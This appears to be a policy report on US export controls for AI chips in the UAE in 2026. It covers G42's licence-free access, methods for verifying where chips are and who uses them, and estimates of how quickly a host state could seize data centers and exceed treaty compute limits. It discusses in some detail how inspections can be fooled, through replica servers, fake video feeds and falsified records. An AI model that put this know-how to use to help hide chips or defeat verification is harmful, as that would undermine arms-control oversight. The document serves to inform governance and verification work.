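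**Government agencies.** UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence, with no end date or limit on quantity. This approval does not extend to state-owned corporations or to the government's contractors and grantees. For host breakout, it deserves at least as much attention as G42, which critics have concentrated on. The agencies that could physically seize a data center can also buy their own chips, and can keep doing so whatever happens to G42.

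**G42 and Core42.** The rule gives the same access to G42 and its cloud computing subsidiary, Core42. It again sets no quantity, so the 35,000-chip ceiling in G42's November licence no longer limits its purchases. The 2024 programme approved specific data centers, but this rule leaves the address column blank for both companies, so the chips are not tied to a particular site.

Eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries can receive chips without a licence and with no end date. Unlike G42 and Core42, they can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception for other controlled equipment that a data center needs, such as thermal cameras.

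The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) and all end users are on the list. Any other company in the UAE still needs a licence, and G42 can't pass chips to an unlisted company without one. The purchaser doesn't have to be on the list, so an unlisted investor could apparently pay for chips that G42 then receives and uses. BIS also intends to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but this doesn't exempt anyone from needing a licence.

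New companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Under the 2024 programme, the Departments of Defense and Energy also took part in the review, but the new procedure mentions neither.

**End-use rules.** Approval does not override part 744 of the regulations, which requires a licence for particular uses, such as weapons programs, and particular users, such as companies on the Entity List, BIS's main blacklist.

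**Expiry.** The approval of G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. (Morgan Lewis at one point mistakenly gives the expiry as 270 days after 6 April 2027, which would be January 2028.) BIS writes in its introduction to the rule that the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again to stay on the list. But the binding text doesn't include that condition, and provides only that the approval expires automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS could therefore extend the approval even if G42 had not become a U.S. company, and G42 would still seem to need a notice from BIS if it had.

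Expiry would end licence-free deliveries, but the rule does not require G42 to return or switch off chips it has already received. Because there is no limit on quantity, the deadline gives the company a reason to import as many chips as it can before April. The supply of chips and of data centre space with power may limit its imports more than the law does.

### Does the rule remove the safeguards?

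Just Security argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments, and that limits on Chinese remote access have lapsed because they existed only in export licences. In a post quoted in Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), Chris McGuire, who led White House policy on chip export controls under President Biden, called the UAE "a back door for China".

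Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and said the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects more narrowly, pointing out that the rule widens access to licence exceptions but, contrary to much of the press coverage, leaves the licensing system in place.

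The critics are right about new chips. The rule doesn't require an approved recipient to provide a security plan, customer list or half-yearly report, or to undergo an on-site review. It adds no new security duties, so its text doesn't support Al Kaissi's claim that it strengthens security. The claim could still be true if G42 keeps up its own measures and gives US officials practical visibility into its clusters. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* describes a meeting where Al Kaissi stressed the need for a "verified" control regime. G42 has good reason to behave well before April, because BIS will decide whether to extend its approval. But this incentive is not a requirement, and it weakens once BIS has decided.

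It is less clear whether conditions still apply to chips that arrived before July, because the rule doesn't address conditions on existing licences. Just Security assumes that these licences no longer apply. The 2024 programme supports that assumption by analogy, since its conditions end once an item needs no licence, but G42 received its first batch under an ordinary licence, not under that programme. An assessor who needs a firm answer should ask BIS or the company.

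Whether G42 can give Chinese companies remote access to the chips depends on whether a customer who rents computing power counts as an "end user". If so, G42 would need a licence to serve any customer not on the list, whether a Chinese company or a bank in Dubai, and the approval would be almost useless to a cloud company. The 2024 Federal Register notice also distinguishes the operator, which is the validated end user, from its customers, which appear on a list the operator submits. The more natural reading is therefore that renting does not make a customer an end user, and that the rule does not stop G42 from renting to Chinese companies in general.

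Part 744 closes only part of the gap. It can cover a customer that is on the Entity List or works on a forbidden weapons program, but not an ordinary Chinese software company. The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent restricts them from owning hardware in the UAE, but not from renting it. Just Security is therefore probably right that the specific limits on remote access were in the licences and that the rule does not replace them.

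Elsewhere, its account overstates the exemption. It describes "state-backed Emirati companies like G42" as free to buy chips, but the rule approves only G42 and Core42 and expressly excludes other state-owned corporations. It also describes these companies as building large data centers "at home and abroad", but the exemption covers chips going to or within the UAE, so a G42 site in another country would fall under the rules for that country.

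The lawyers are right about the licensing system, but that offers little reassurance about the chips. The UAE government, G42 and the eight American companies no longer need a licence, and they include most of the buyers with announced plans for large AI data centers in the country. The companies that still need one are mostly minor buyers.

The table applies to chips that G42 has imported since 10 July 2026.

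| Condition | Is the text public? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese equipment | No, only descriptions by G42 and the press | Not in the rule; depends on G42's own policy and any contracts |
| Screening of customers and staff | No | Not in the rule; depends on G42's own policy |
| Regular reports to BIS | No, only the phrase in the November 2025 statement | Not in the rule |
| Monitoring system for US officials | No, only testimony to Congress | Agreed by February 2026; legal force unknown |
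| Protection of model weights | No known text | Not in the rule |
| Microsoft and G42 assurance agreement | No | Presumably still in force as a contract |
| Matching investment in the United States | Pledges only | Not in the rule |
| Licence before passing chips to an unlisted company | Yes | In force |
| End-use and end-user rules of part 744 | Yes | In force |
| Expiry of licence-free access | Yes | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |

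Humain still depends on individual licences, so the unpublished conditions of November 2025 presumably remain in force in Saudi Arabia.

### Will G42 become a US company?

According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42. The first reports described smaller plans. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 15 July 2026 that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* summarises two Bloomberg stories from early September. Bloomberg first reported that G42 was holding exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars from outside investors, and two days later that it was considering selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to secure its access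 to chips.

According to TNW's more detailed account of the second Bloomberg story, the options included an American majority shareholder and a new company set up in the United States. G42 had not made a final decision, and its representative declined to comment on possible transactions. By early December 2026, with four months left, no sale had been publicly announced.

Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what it means to "become U.S. companies", and nobody outside the negotiations knows what would qualify. BIS could require American investors to hold most of the shares, or it could accept a U.S. headquarters or just U.S. registration. G42's shareholders already include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, alongside the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

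These versions would affect breakout very differently. If an American cloud company bought a majority, replaced the management and took over the administrator passwords, G42's data centers would become much more like the cloud-company site described earlier, which the host can take only by open seizure. If passive investors bought 51 percent of the shares and the same people kept running the data centers, the American owners would have rights in court but little ability to stop a forbidden job. A new company in Delaware that held the chips on paper might change even less. In all cases the chips would remain in Abu Dhabi, within reach of the UAE's police and army. An assessor should therefore find out who appoints the operators and who can lock them out, as well as who owns the shares.

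### Conditions can disappear faster than chips

The Trump administration agreed on its framework with the UAE in May 2025 and attached unpublished conditions to G42's chip purchases that November. Those conditions lasted less than eight months, until the administration exempted the company from licensing in July 2026.

In the Federal Register notice, BIS justified the change that ended the conditions by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran and its investments, not an inspection showing that the conditions were no longer necessary. BIS praised the country's export control system and mentioned that BIS has an export control officer there, but did not report whether G42 had met its own conditions. Just Security suggests that financial ties between the president's family and G42's chairman may also have helped. Helberg had already rejected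 that suggestion about the earlier chip approvals, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

Outsiders had no chance to object to the rule because export control rules are exempt from the usual public comment period. It took effect on 10 July, four days before its formal publication. A later administration could tighten the rules just as quickly, but this would stop only new deliveries.

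For each condition, an assessor should record when it ends and who can waive it. BIS can waive a licence condition on its own, but changing the agreement between Microsoft and G42 requires at least both companies to agree. It is also worth estimating detection and breakout times twice, once with every current condition in force and once with only those that Washington could not end on its own. China, or any other state that relies on the conditions without a say in them, should give more weight to the second estimate.

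## Check where the chips are and who uses them

How long a violation goes unnoticed depends on its type. Someone can move chips off the site, let a forbidden customer use them, or run a forbidden job for a permitted customer. Each needs its own check, and a site can pass one while failing the others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts the available methods the same way, by location, user and use. Its ratings of the methods are judgements, not test results, and several of the methods are not yet used to enforce export controls.

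### Counting the chips

The simplest location check is to compare the serial numbers in the building with a list of the chips delivered there. BIS does not necessarily have such a list. Its licence records and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are in a particular building, and as Avellar and Grunewald point out, its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. (Operators approved under the 2024 data center programme do have to keep them.)

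In the UAE, the July 2026 rule has made it harder to list where the chips are and who uses them. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all goods, according to the Federal Register notice. Where those applications would have been for chips, BIS loses a record of the buyer, quantity and declared use. The rule also does not tie G42's chips to particular sites, so an inspector would first have to ask which buildings to visit.

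The inspector does not have to check every machine. If a fraction f of the chips has gone, the probability that a random sample of n serial numbers includes no missing chip is about

(1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose that 350 of 35,000 chips, or 1 percent, have left the site. A random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. If 3,500 had left, a sample of 29 would be enough. Smaller losses require larger samples to detect, but they matter less for breakout.

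Detection time therefore depends mostly on how often inspectors visit. With one visit a year, a missing chip goes unnoticed for six months on average and twelve at worst. In the UAE, the July rule requires no visits. Avellar and Grunewald consider inspections effective but too costly for routine use. They doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 would give it all the resources it needs.

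Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas took the place of servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as someone else during an inspection. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites NBC in valuing the equipment at $2.5 billion in what appears to be the same case. Assuming a cost of $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips, more than Washington approved for G42 in November 2025. An inspector can guard against replicas by checking that the machines run. A stronger test is to have each sampled chip identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key.

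Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data center. Auditors therefore have to give the staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack.

BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a site's chips were missing and BIS requested ten a month, it would have a 65 percent chance of detecting this in the first month and a 96 percent chance within three. The burden would be tolerable. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace roughly 160 a year, and ten requests a month would add another 120. But BIS has no such programme, and it would first need a central registry of who owns which chip.

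All these methods apply only to sites that inspectors know about. Before 1991, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq and missed the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. The gap in Malaysia's trade figures suggests a similar problem with chips, since some may never have reached a declared data center.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to convert such delays into distances and combine several distances to locate the chip.

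Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back,

maximum distance = delay × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2.

Suppose a landmark in Abu Dhabi receives the signed reply after 6 milliseconds. Through fibre, the signal can have travelled at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and signing takes time. The chip is not in China, whose western edge is about 2,400 kilometres from Abu Dhabi. A reply from there would take at least 24 milliseconds through fibre and at least 16 by radio, which travels at the full speed of light.

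The example also shows how imprecise the method is, since a circle of 600 kilometres around Abu Dhabi includes Qatar, much of Oman and part of southern Iran. More landmarks would narrow the area, but Scher and Thiergart still rate the precision as relatively low. Signal delay cannot show whether chips are in G42's data center or in an army base next door.

The location check is good at detecting smuggling but poor at detecting misuse by the host. If the host seized a site and cut its network connection, all the chips would stop replying at once, and the landmark operators would know within hours, although a power failure would look the same at first. But if the host left the chips connected and ran its own jobs on them, the replies would not change.

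A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because congestion or a deliberate detour can delay any signal. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby only if the verifier calculates distance using the physical speed limit. Some systems assume the lower speed of typical internet traffic, and can place a chip too close when its connection is unusually fast. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key or takes control of a landmark. Losing control of a landmark is a real risk in the Gulf, because any landmark close enough to be useful would be in the host country or a neighbouring one. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't reply.

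Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks.

As of early December 2026, no published US rule requires chips to have location verification. Engineers have built a basic prototype for H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing the technology, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, can indicate which country a customer's chips are in, but customers choose whether to use it.

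The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. Congress is considering including it in the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

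Even if the act passes, it may not lead to signal-delay checks, because the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism and could choose on-site audits or company attestations instead. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. The objection is sound, since an owner who knows the date can prepare. The text also applies to chips that are exported or transferred, so chips already installed in the UAE when the requirement begins would apparently be exempt unless they changed hands. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which a chip could not connect to a network until someone had verified its operating licence.

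### Chinese customers of data centers abroad

A company can use AI chips without buying or moving any. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, collects the evidence that Chinese companies do this in third countries:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science.
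- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian data centers.
- Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s, another Blackwell chip.
- At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

These arrangements were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, and would have been legal even in a US data center. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. Tan calls the evidence on third countries solid, though at least one case, INF Tech, comes from a press report. Much less is known about Chinese use of data centers in the United States.

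The cases differ in size. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Tencent's 15,000 chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, roughly the size of Mistral's whole cluster in France.

Counting chips cannot detect any of this. An inspector who visited the Japanese data center before and after Tencent became a customer would have found all 15,000 chips in place both times, with the right serial numbers, the same signal delay, and the same owner. Only the operator's account records would have changed.

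Checking who uses the chips therefore requires examining customers and records. Before a sale or rental, the seller collects the customer's registered name, owners, directors and intended use, and checks them against the US government's lists of restricted companies. For riskier customers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend tracing ownership through specialised databases. This can expose a simple front company, but a well-hidden owner may not appear in any database. Because the screening happens only once, it will also miss a customer that later changes hands or resells its computing time.

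Login and billing records can reveal changes in who uses the chips, but only if someone outside the company reads them. Under the 2024 data center programme, operators report to BIS every six months, so a forbidden customer could go unnoticed for that long, plus the time BIS takes to read the report. Without a reporting duty, the customer could go unnoticed indefinitely. Journalists rather than inspectors made the INF Tech arrangement public.

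### The rules of May and November 2026

Until autumn 2026, US rules mainly dealt with Chinese companies that bought chips abroad. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried Chinese firms had used the gap to buy banned chips through overseas subsidiaries.

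The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS presented the guidance as a clarification. Mondaq, a legal news service, points out that exporters can't rely on a buyer's location and have to trace its ownership before shipping.

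The guidance lets genuine data center operators that already use such chips keep using and servicing them until further notice, provided they otherwise follow the regulations. Chinese-owned operators may therefore still be running chips they acquired during the confusion, and an inspector who finds these chips has not necessarily found a continuing violation.

The guidance also did not restrict rentals, so a company in Shanghai could still rent 10,000 chips from a Malaysian operator, even though its own Malaysian subsidiary could not buy them without a licence.

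In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed rentals in a new rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in the same group of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has US headquarters or a US parent.

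The rule's starting date is uncertain. Morrison Foerster reports that it took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives 90 days, which would put the start in mid-February 2027. Both could be right if the remote-access part has a later compliance date than the rest, so operators should check the rule's text.

The November rule narrows the gap that the July rule left in the UAE. Approved recipients there are still subject to end-use controls, including the new requirement, so G42 presumably needs a licence for new chips if they go to a data center that serves Chinese companies on a significant scale. The rule's effect on chips already installed is less clear. A customer might also stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several data centers.

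BIS still has to find out who the customers are. Without a customer list from G42, it would have to learn of a violation from the company, an informant, an investigation or the press.

### What a training run reveals, and to whom

Even a permitted customer can run a forbidden job. The data center's operator is in the best position to notice, because it knows how many chips each customer has, how long the customer has them, and how heavily they are used. The operator can use these figures to estimate the size of a training run in FLOP without reading the customer's data.

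A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A customer running 15,000 of them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days would use about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly five times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. With daily measurements, the operator could see within days that the customer was on course to exceed a limit.

This calculation gives an upper limit on the size of a single run, because the customer may have divided the time among several smaller ones. The pattern of use helps identify a large training run, which typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. The load from people using a finished model instead rises and falls during the day.

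A customer can also spread one run over several operators. If five operators each supplied a fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP, each would measure only about one GPT-4-sized run. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share usage data, as banks do to detect fraud.

The purpose of a computing job is harder to establish than its size. An auditor can check whether a customer's declared use fits its business and ask, for example, why a small biology laboratory needs thousands of chips. But a front company with a plausible business would pass this check, and some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons research, may not need much computing power. Inspecting the job itself would reveal more. Tan notes that cloud companies have the technical means to monitor customers' work but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy.

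The supplier's government knows much less than the operator does. BIS receives usage data only if a licence or programme requires it. Washington can also use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan mentions this as a possible reason to let Chinese companies keep renting.

G42 has volunteered to reveal more about its chips. In February 2026, it announced a framework that would verify the location and physical control of its US chips, log access, and use cryptographic methods to track how much computing each cluster does (The National, 2026). The announcement describes what G42 "intends" to build, and Avellar and Grunewald still listed the framework as under development in September. If it works as described, it would cover all three checks at one company. But G42 would run it, and the company offers contact only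 with "relevant regulatory authorities", presumably American and Emirati ones.

The published arrangements give outside inspectors, such as those from an international body or a rival state, no right to any of this information. BIS deals with exporters and operators, and the Microsoft–G42 agreement is a contract between two companies. None of them has much reason to admit a third party, because usage records reveal customers' business plans and an inspector with deeper access might be able to copy model weights. In November 2026 the UAE, the United States and eight other states, but not China, signed a declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

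In principle, the chips could produce the evidence themselves by recording traces of their activity for confidential analysis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) rates this approach as the most transparent, but says it has unsolved technical problems and severe security risks. One problem is trust in the supplier, since Chinese inspectors would have to believe records produced by chips that an American company designed. Existing chips might also be too insecure for this, in which case the owner would have to replace them.

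### A US cloud company and a state-owned company

The table applies the three checks to the two kinds of site compared earlier. The times are rough estimates of how soon BIS could learn of a violation, based on the procedures above.

| Check | Site run by a US cloud company | Site run by a local state-owned company |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips still there? | Days: the company's own systems show missing machines, and BIS can demand the records in the United States | Months: BIS learns from the next report or inspection, if there is one |
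| Who is using them? | Days to weeks once BIS asks, because US law reaches the account records | Up to six months with half-yearly reports; no upper limit without them |
| What are they computing? | Days for the size of a run, if the company looks and reports it | No upper limit unless a licence or contract gives outsiders the usage data |

Both operators can measure the same things equally quickly, but US courts can reach the US company's headquarters, executives and assets, while the state-owned company answers to the government that might order the violation. Most of the methods depend at least partly on records from the company under inspection, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. If the host wanted to break out, it could order a state-owned company to supply false records.

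The US company also has a reason not to check its customers too closely, because it earns money from each one. If it ran a forbidden job itself, the engineers who would normally report the violation would be committing it.

Licences can make it easier to check chips at a state-owned site. Humain still needs licences, and when BIS approved its chips in November 2025, BIS committed to monitoring compliance with the reporting requirements (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). BIS may therefore now know more about Humain's chips than about those G42 has imported since July.

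Stargate UAE falls between the two columns. OpenAI, as the user, would notice immediately if its own jobs stopped, but it might not learn what G42 was running on the rest of the site.

The choice of operator makes little difference to China, because every estimate in the table assumes access to information that goes to Washington. Chinese officials can examine satellite images and may have intelligence sources, but they can't count the chips, read the customer list or measure a training run at either site. They would need a treaty to get that access.

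## Estimate how fast the host could break out

A host that decides to break a limit has to take control of the chips, get them working on its own project and train the model. Its breakout time is the sum of the three:

T = time to take control + time to restart + C / (N × f × u).

C is the FLOP the training run needs, N the number of chips, f the FLOP each chip can perform per second, and u the share of that speed it reaches in practice. AI developers use the same relation to calculate C when they report the size of their runs under the EU's AI Act. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a family of models for national use, multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, the speed of each chip and the utilisation to get 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its largest model.

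No treaty limits training runs, so C has to come from a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for enforcing AI agreements, lists four proposals that set a fixed limit on the size of a run. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the estimates below use both ends of that range.

### Training time

NVIDIA advertises 360 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 GB300s, or 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. This figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half of the multiplications and that large training runs rarely use. The cloud company Verda gives 180 petaFLOPS for the same rack without sparsity, so f is 2.5 × 10¹⁵. This is consistent with NVIDIA's technical description of the chip, which lists 5 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, because 16-bit arithmetic runs at half that speed.

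If u is 0.4, each GB300 performs 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. The 35,000 chips that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025 would perform about 3.0 × 10²⁴ useful FLOP a day. The reported yearly limit for the whole UAE is 500,000 chips, which would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ a day.

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a published estimate, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That run would take 165 days on the smaller site and 12 on the larger one. But newer models have probably needed more. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's model code-named Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP each. The estimate is based on hardware, since 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10²⁷ figure is an outsider's inference, but it is the best available for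 a frontier run in 2026, and it equals the highest of the proposed treaty ceilings.

| Training run | FLOP | 35,000 GB300s | 500,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest proposed treaty ceiling | 10²⁴ | 8 hours | 33 minutes |
| EU threshold for stricter rules | 10²⁵ | 3.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 165 days | 12 days |
| Frontier run in 2026, and highest proposed ceiling | 10²⁷ | 331 days | 23 days |
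| Five times the 2026 frontier run | 5 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 years | 116 days |

The last row shows where the frontier would be a year later if training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports for the period since 2020.

Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* also cap processing speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other at 10²⁰. The 35,000 chips have a combined peak of 8.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so they would exceed the lower cap as soon as the host switched them on.

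Every input to the formula is uncertain, and some of the errors are large. In the base case, the run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 35,000 chips takes 331 days.

The share u is the hardest to predict because it depends on the skill of the engineers. *EngGPT2* (2026), which documents another national model, reports an average of 21 percent and a peak of 31 percent. At 21 percent the run would take 630 days. *Thomson* treats 30 percent as a conservative assumption and reports as much as 85 percent for one stage of training, but its measurements come from a small model. A run on tens of thousands of chips loses more time to communication and breakdowns, so a host would probably do worse.

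Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles f and cuts the run to 165 days. The forum commenter thinks most leading developers now train this way. But 8-bit training is harder to do well, so a team that has just lost its foreign engineers might prefer the slower method.

N should include only the chips the host can use. If half the chips must keep serving ministries and banks, the run takes 661 days. The confirmed N for the UAE as of December 2026 is even smaller. Microsoft's installed chips there have the computing power of about 2,700 GB300s, which would take almost 12 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but only about four days to perform 10²⁴.

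Finally, C covers only the final run. Developers also use a lot of computing on experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller. A host that has never trained a frontier model can't skip the experiments, and if they needed as much computing as the final run, the 331 days would double.

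Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the practical limit on a training run at about nine months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would finish before a longer one. A host under embargo can't get better chips by waiting, so it might accept a longer run than a company would. Even so, 35,000 GB300s are too few for a frontier run in 16-bit arithmetic, and just about enough in 8-bit if everything else goes well.

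### Taking control and restarting

The host can take control of a site almost immediately if a state-owned company runs it, because the company's staff already operate the machines. A week is a reasonable allowance for stopping other customers' jobs and loading the host's own.

Police could occupy a site run by a US cloud company in a few hours, but the company's engineers abroad could meanwhile lock the accounts, shut down machines or delete encryption keys. The host could prevent this by cutting the network connection first, but that would also cut off any management software that runs outside the country, leaving the host with machines it could not log in to.

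The host would have to reset the chips by hand, install its own operating system and drivers, and configure the network that lets thousands of chips work on one job. Then it would need training code and data, and time to test everything at full scale. Nvidia's chips would be easier to run because many engineers outside the company know their software. Far fewer know how to run Amazon's Trainium chips, which Amazon plans to install alongside Nvidia's GB300s in Saudi Arabia.

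No government is known to have seized an AI data center and trained a model on it, so the restart time is a guess. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* assumes that a new site needs 150 days between finishing the building's roof and first operation, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. A seized site already has its racks and cables, so a competent team should need less time. The estimates below use 3 days for the takeover and 60 for the restart. A restart time anywhere from two weeks to five months would be defensible, and a host that had lawfully rehearsed on its own share of the chips would be near the lower end.

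### A host that starts without chips

A host with no chips has to buy them and build a data center for them. On the figures given earlier, that takes at least four months for a frontier site and 12 months for a gigawatt site. xAI apparently set the four-month record with its first data center in Memphis, which it built in 122 days according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*.

Few builders come close to these times. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI's second site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months. Epoch AI currently estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years. At the power use per chip given earlier, 35,000 GB300s need 80 to 100 megawatts and 500,000 need more than a gigawatt. The four-month figure therefore suits the smaller site, and the 12-month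 figure suits the larger one.

The table adds up the whole formula, with f at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and u at 0.4.

| Starting point | Chips | Time before training | Total for 10²⁴ FLOP | Total for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site run by a state-owned company | 35,000 | 7 days | 7 days | 338 days |
| Site run by a US cloud company | 35,000 | 63 days | 63 days | 394 days |
| No chips, record construction speed | 35,000 | 122 days | 122 days | 453 days |
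| Site run by a state-owned company | 500,000 | 7 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Site run by a US cloud company | 500,000 | 63 days | 63 days | 86 days |
| No chips, fastest planned construction | 500,000 | 365 days | 365 days | 388 days |

For a frontier-sized run on 35,000 chips, training takes so long that the other terms hardly matter. Hosting saves the country two to four months out of fifteen. With 500,000 chips, it saves ten to twelve months out of thirteen, or about two years if construction takes as long as Epoch AI expects.

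The rows without chips optimistically assume that the chips arrive during construction. A host planning to break a limit would probably not get a US licence, so it would have to smuggle the chips or buy Chinese ones. Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled to China through 2025 is equivalent to roughly 260,000 GB300s. A determined state might therefore smuggle 35,000, but is unlikely to smuggle 500,000 within a year.

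For the 10²⁴ limit, however, the same rows are too pessimistic. A thousand GB300s could finish a run of that size in 12 days, and they would fit in an ordinary data center of the kind many countries already have. Enforcing a limit this low would require tracking small clusters everywhere, and removing the large hosted sites would add little warning time.

Construction time also affects how quickly parties should be able to leave a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a notice period of four months, so that the signatories can stay ahead if a state outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the compute limit and starts building. A state that already hosts 500,000 chips would not need to build anything, so it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in one to three months, before the others were free to raise their own limit in response.

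### What the supplier can cut off

After a seizure, the United States would presumably stop all deliveries, withdraw its companies' engineers and end support for the equipment. How much this slows the host depends on which term of the formula it affects.

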